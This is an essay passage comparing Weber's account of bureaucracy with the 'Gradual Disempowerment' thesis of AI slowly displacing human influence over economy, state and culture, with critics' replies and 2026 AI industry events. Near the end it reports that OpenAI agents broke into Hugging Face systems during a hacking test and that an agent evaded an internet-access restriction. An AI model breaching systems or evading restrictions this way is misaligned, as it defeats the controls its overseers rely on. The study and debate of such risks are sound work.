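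Something similar could start before any AI system takes over the work. If students expect software to replace accountants, fewer of them will study accounting, and firms that cannot find accountants will have more reason to buy the software. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It makes returning to human workers harder but not impossible. A town that dismissed its permit clerks could probably train new ones in a few years, as long as someone still knew the job. Neither account proves that the change would be permanent, and no AI has yet run a state.

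### A machine that no longer needs its cogs

The "human machine" that Weber described in Vienna could replace any one of its cogs, but it stopped if enough of them stopped together, as in the general strike against the Kapp Putsch in 1920. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that begins when a general strike would make no difference. Kulveit and colleagues fear what would happen to people once they were no longer part of the machine, whereas Weber feared that they could not leave it.

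This difference changes what would count as a remedy. Someone who accepts Weber's diagnosis might welcome automation, as Marcuse did, because it could free people from work that makes cogs of them. On the 2025 argument, people freed from work would lose the bargaining power that made their employers and governments listen. A shorter working week could be good on both views, but ending work entirely might be very bad on the 2025 argument.

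Many people may spend years between these situations, working alongside AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in people's real use of language models, and its discussion connects this use with the 2025 argument. Teams of people and AI systems might produce work that expresses different values from the work people would do alone, and still win the business because they are faster or more capable. A charity's grant officer who lets a model draft all her decisions may find that the charity now favors applicants who write the way the model does. She still has her job and signs every letter. Weber's picture of the official as a cog describes her quite well, but the danger in her case is the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

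### Whether human staff would refuse

Weber and *Gradual Disempowerment* disagree more directly about the people who carry out orders. The paper treats officials' discretion as a safeguard, because people apply the law with some judgment and even a totalitarian ruler needs human agents, who may hesitate. Weber expected officials to provide little protection, since his ethic of office required them to obey once their objections had failed.

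Russia's February Revolution of 1917, the year Weber wrote about the living machine, supports the idea that a government's dependence on human soldiers is a safeguard. On March 11, soldiers in Petrograd fired on demonstrators. The next day a regiment that had taken part in the shooting mutinied, and most of the garrison followed. Within the week the tsar had abdicated. He could not have lost his capital through a mutiny if machines had guarded it.

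But soldiers in many other countries have kept firing, and office staff seem to refuse even less often. Robodebt had human officials at every level, and some of them protected the scheme. People are probably more likely to refuse when the order is shocking and they face the victim in person. A clerk who sends a letter demanding the wrong sum has not been given a shocking order and does not see the victim. If so, human staff offer real but unreliable protection against massacres and coups, and little against ordinary administrative injustice. Replacing soldiers and police with AI would then remove far more of the safeguard than replacing permit clerks.

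Weber's work also suggests that officials frustrate good rulers as well as bad ones, a complication that Kulveit and colleagues mention only briefly. An elected minister with obedient software might deliver a school meals programme that officials would have obstructed. Whether that is a gain depends on the aims of later ministers, whom the software would also obey.

### Character, influence and survival

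Weber feared for the character of people in offices and factories, including those who were content there. Kulveit and colleagues worry about whether people can get what they want and, in the worst case, whether they survive. They warn that people might become like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* comes closest to Weber in its discussion of culture. It points out that harmful ideologies have always had a limit, because an ideology that destroys its followers has nobody left to spread it. AI systems could remove that limit by writing and spreading such ideas without human followers. They could also produce entertainment attractive enough to turn people into passive consumers.

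Defining alignment by what people want creates a problem. If AI-made culture gradually taught people to want only what the system supplied, institutions would satisfy them completely and count as perfectly aligned. Kulveit and colleagues recognize that culture shapes what people want, but think we can still judge how different cultures affect human welfare. Such judgments need a standard beyond people's wishes. Weber had one and was open about imposing it. The fear Kulveit and colleagues describe is easier to accept than Weber's for people who reject his standard, because hardly anyone wants to starve or lose all say in public affairs.

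### Rival powers and shifted burdens

Weber hoped that private and public bureaucracies would hold each other back if they remained separate. Kulveit and colleagues respond to a similar hope, that the economy, the state and culture will keep one another in order, by noting that the links between these systems carry harmful influence as readily as good. For example, tobacco companies used their money for decades to sway both governments and public attitudes.

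"Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that using one system to correct another can backfire. Suppose AI leaves most citizens without wages, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everybody an income. Nobody would go hungry, but citizens who used to finance the state would depend on its payments, and the government would have a new way to punish people whose opinions it dislikes. Giving the state more power to protect culture from AI raises the same problem, because officials would decide what people may read. Stronger democratic control over the state would help only if AI-made culture had not already distorted what voters think.

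In the online essay *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit complains that people he talks to keep answering a worry about one system by pointing to another. If he raises lost wages, they say the state will redistribute income, and if he raises the state, they say democratic culture will restrain it. He finds each answer reasonable on its own, but the economy, the state and culture would all be losing their need for people at the same time.

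Weber would have readily understood the point about payments, since he expected company welfare schemes to tie workers to their firms. He might have disputed the rest, because his safeguard depended on a conflict of interest between the employer and the public authority, which a miner could use even if neither cared about him. It is unclear whether the authority would still side with the miner once it no longer needed his work, his taxes or his consent.

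The history of tobacco suggests that economic motives matter. In 1998, 46 American states won a settlement of about 206 billion dollars from the cigarette companies, after states had sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. The states did restrain the companies, though slowly, and they did so because sick citizens cost them money. A state with no financial stake in its citizens' health might have left the companies alone. But doctors, journalists and voters would still have demanded action, so the case does not show that checks fail without an economic motive. Weber's separate hierarchies of state and business are worth keeping either way, but they protect people less if neither hierarchy still needs them.

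Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies that include measuring human influence, limiting what AI may decide or own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind others. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger sympathetic to their argument, writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution either.

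### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) gives the most thorough sociological criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, where he finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He says that Kulveit and colleagues account for feedback that makes things worse but not for feedback that would slow the process. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and then organize.

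His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm laborers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He admits that such revolts often had little lasting effect. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the machines stayed in use. He also imagines a future conflict between people who live off the AI economy, whom he calls "AI-loyalists," and radicals whom it has left with nothing.

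Duvenaud expects protest to make matters worse. He told Wiblin that modern states can tolerate civil disobedience because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 percent of adults had nothing else to do, governments might feel they had to restrict protest in order to function. Governments would also lose a reason for allowing freedom, since they would no longer need people to move about and work. The introduction to Weber's essay in *The Anthropology of the State* similarly describes bureaucratic organization as a modern means of quelling protest and inhibiting social change.

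The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which Jedlička cites as an early case of resistance, can support either side. The writers stayed out for 148 days and won rules on AI, including that studios cannot require them to use it, so organized people did change how an industry uses the technology. But they won because the studios needed scripts that only they could supply, and people whom the studios did not need would not have had that leverage.

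So the timing of resistance matters more than whether people resist at all. Jedlička's idea of a "social singularity" is a good answer to this problem. He means a break in society that people's expectation of powerful AI causes before the technology arrives. If people believed the warnings early enough, they could act while their labor was still needed and keep the forecast from coming true. He also relies on the psychological theory of reactance, which holds that people try to restore a freedom when they see it threatened. Reactance works best when the threat is visible, and a gradual loss may never give people a clear moment to object, especially if incomes are rising.

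Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, because their laws and institutions differ. This is a fair criticism of any forecast of a uniform outcome. It would be more reassuring if countries could protect human influence without losing out to those that did not. He accepts that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and he does not claim that the unrest would succeed.

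### Owners, kings and landlords

Other critics accept that most people might lose influence but doubt that everybody would. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Unless the AI systems went wrong, a few people, such as heads of government and of AI companies, would hold great power. A few dozen leaders with truthful AI advisers ought to foresee the danger of everyone losing power and agree to avoid it. The writer guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned systems.

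In Weber's account, the tsars owned the state in a sense, but their officials still got the better of them by knowing more. Truthful AI advisers would remove much of that disadvantage, and a ruler could set separately built systems to argue against each other, as some kings did with their councils. But he would have to know that the advisers were truthful, which would be hard for him to check.

Jan Kulveit raises a different doubt in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*. He argues that a powerful company or government will probably build the most capable systems, which will serve that institution's goals rather than those of any one person inside it. By then, weaker AI will already have changed how the institution works. Weber too expected the apparatus to absorb the people who took charge of it.

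Duvenaud answers the argument about ownership with the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections but missed most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He admitted to Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why human owners could not keep collecting some small rent forever.

A case Weber knew well suggests that people can keep influence for decades after their economic importance begins to fade. In his Freiburg lecture of 1895, he warned that it was dangerous for an economically declining class to hold political power, meaning the landowners of eastern Prussia. Foreign grain was undercutting them, but they had obtained protective tariffs, and they kept their grip on the officer corps, the administration and the Prussian parliament until 1918. They managed this partly because they still staffed the army and the state, two of the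 places where Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the announcement by Kulveit and colleagues, asked whether a peaceful loss of human power would be bad. Aristocrats lost their position, and few people regret it. But an aristocrat's grandchildren could become bankers or voters in the society that replaced his, whereas if all humans lost their influence, their descendants would have no other human group to join. Duvenaud replies to this kind of argument that people now alive should decide what they hand on, rather than leave it to a race that nobody chose.

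### How fast institutions change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, however fast the systems improve in the laboratory. Electricity made factories much more productive only after they changed their layout and ways of working, nearly forty years after the first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to consist increasingly of supervising AI.

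Slow adoption of AI does not contradict the 2025 argument for gradual disempowerment, which concerns the direction of change, not its timing. It would give people time to notice the problem and respond while institutions still needed them. It would also give them longer to get used to losing power, so the delay would help only if they used it to respond.

The main disagreement is about supervision. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to firms that do not. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. The record of self-driving cars so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up the robotaxi business. Waymo, a more cautious rival, kept growing. But a public regulator withdrew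 Cruise's permits, so the outcome depended on a state that still wanted to protect pedestrians. And if AI systems become more reliable than the people who check them, firms will have less commercial reason to check, even though people may have other reasons to stay in charge.

### Competition and restraint among AI developers in 2026

AI companies are a useful test of whether competitors can hold back. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Weber's older merchants would have understood the reasoning that a firm that stops alone loses its place while others continue the work.

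Events in the summer suggested the opposite. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent evaded a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a much wider pause, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

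These pauses show that someone inside a leading AI company can order it to stop, and that the company can withstand at least a brief pause. That counts against the claim that competition leaves developers no choice. Weber's excuse for the individual businessman was weakest where there were few competitors and large margins, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to coordinate, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Such a deal would need someone to enforce it, as a price agreement among the cloth merchants would.

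The pauses are weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment itself. The companies stopped because their systems had acted outside their limits, a sudden and visible danger, and not because too many offices were handing decisions to AI. Software that does exactly what its buyers want gives no such warning, so a developer would have much less reason to withdraw it.

Governments could enforce an agreement, but the US government has shown little wish to do so. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed on September 29 never to "stifle" AI. On the same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. Washington and Beijing did agree in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. That could help them manage an emergency, but it does not limit how far either country replaces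 people with AI. So far the US position fits Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that states will be reluctant to slow down while they have rivals. It is also the policy of one administration, which American voters can still replace.
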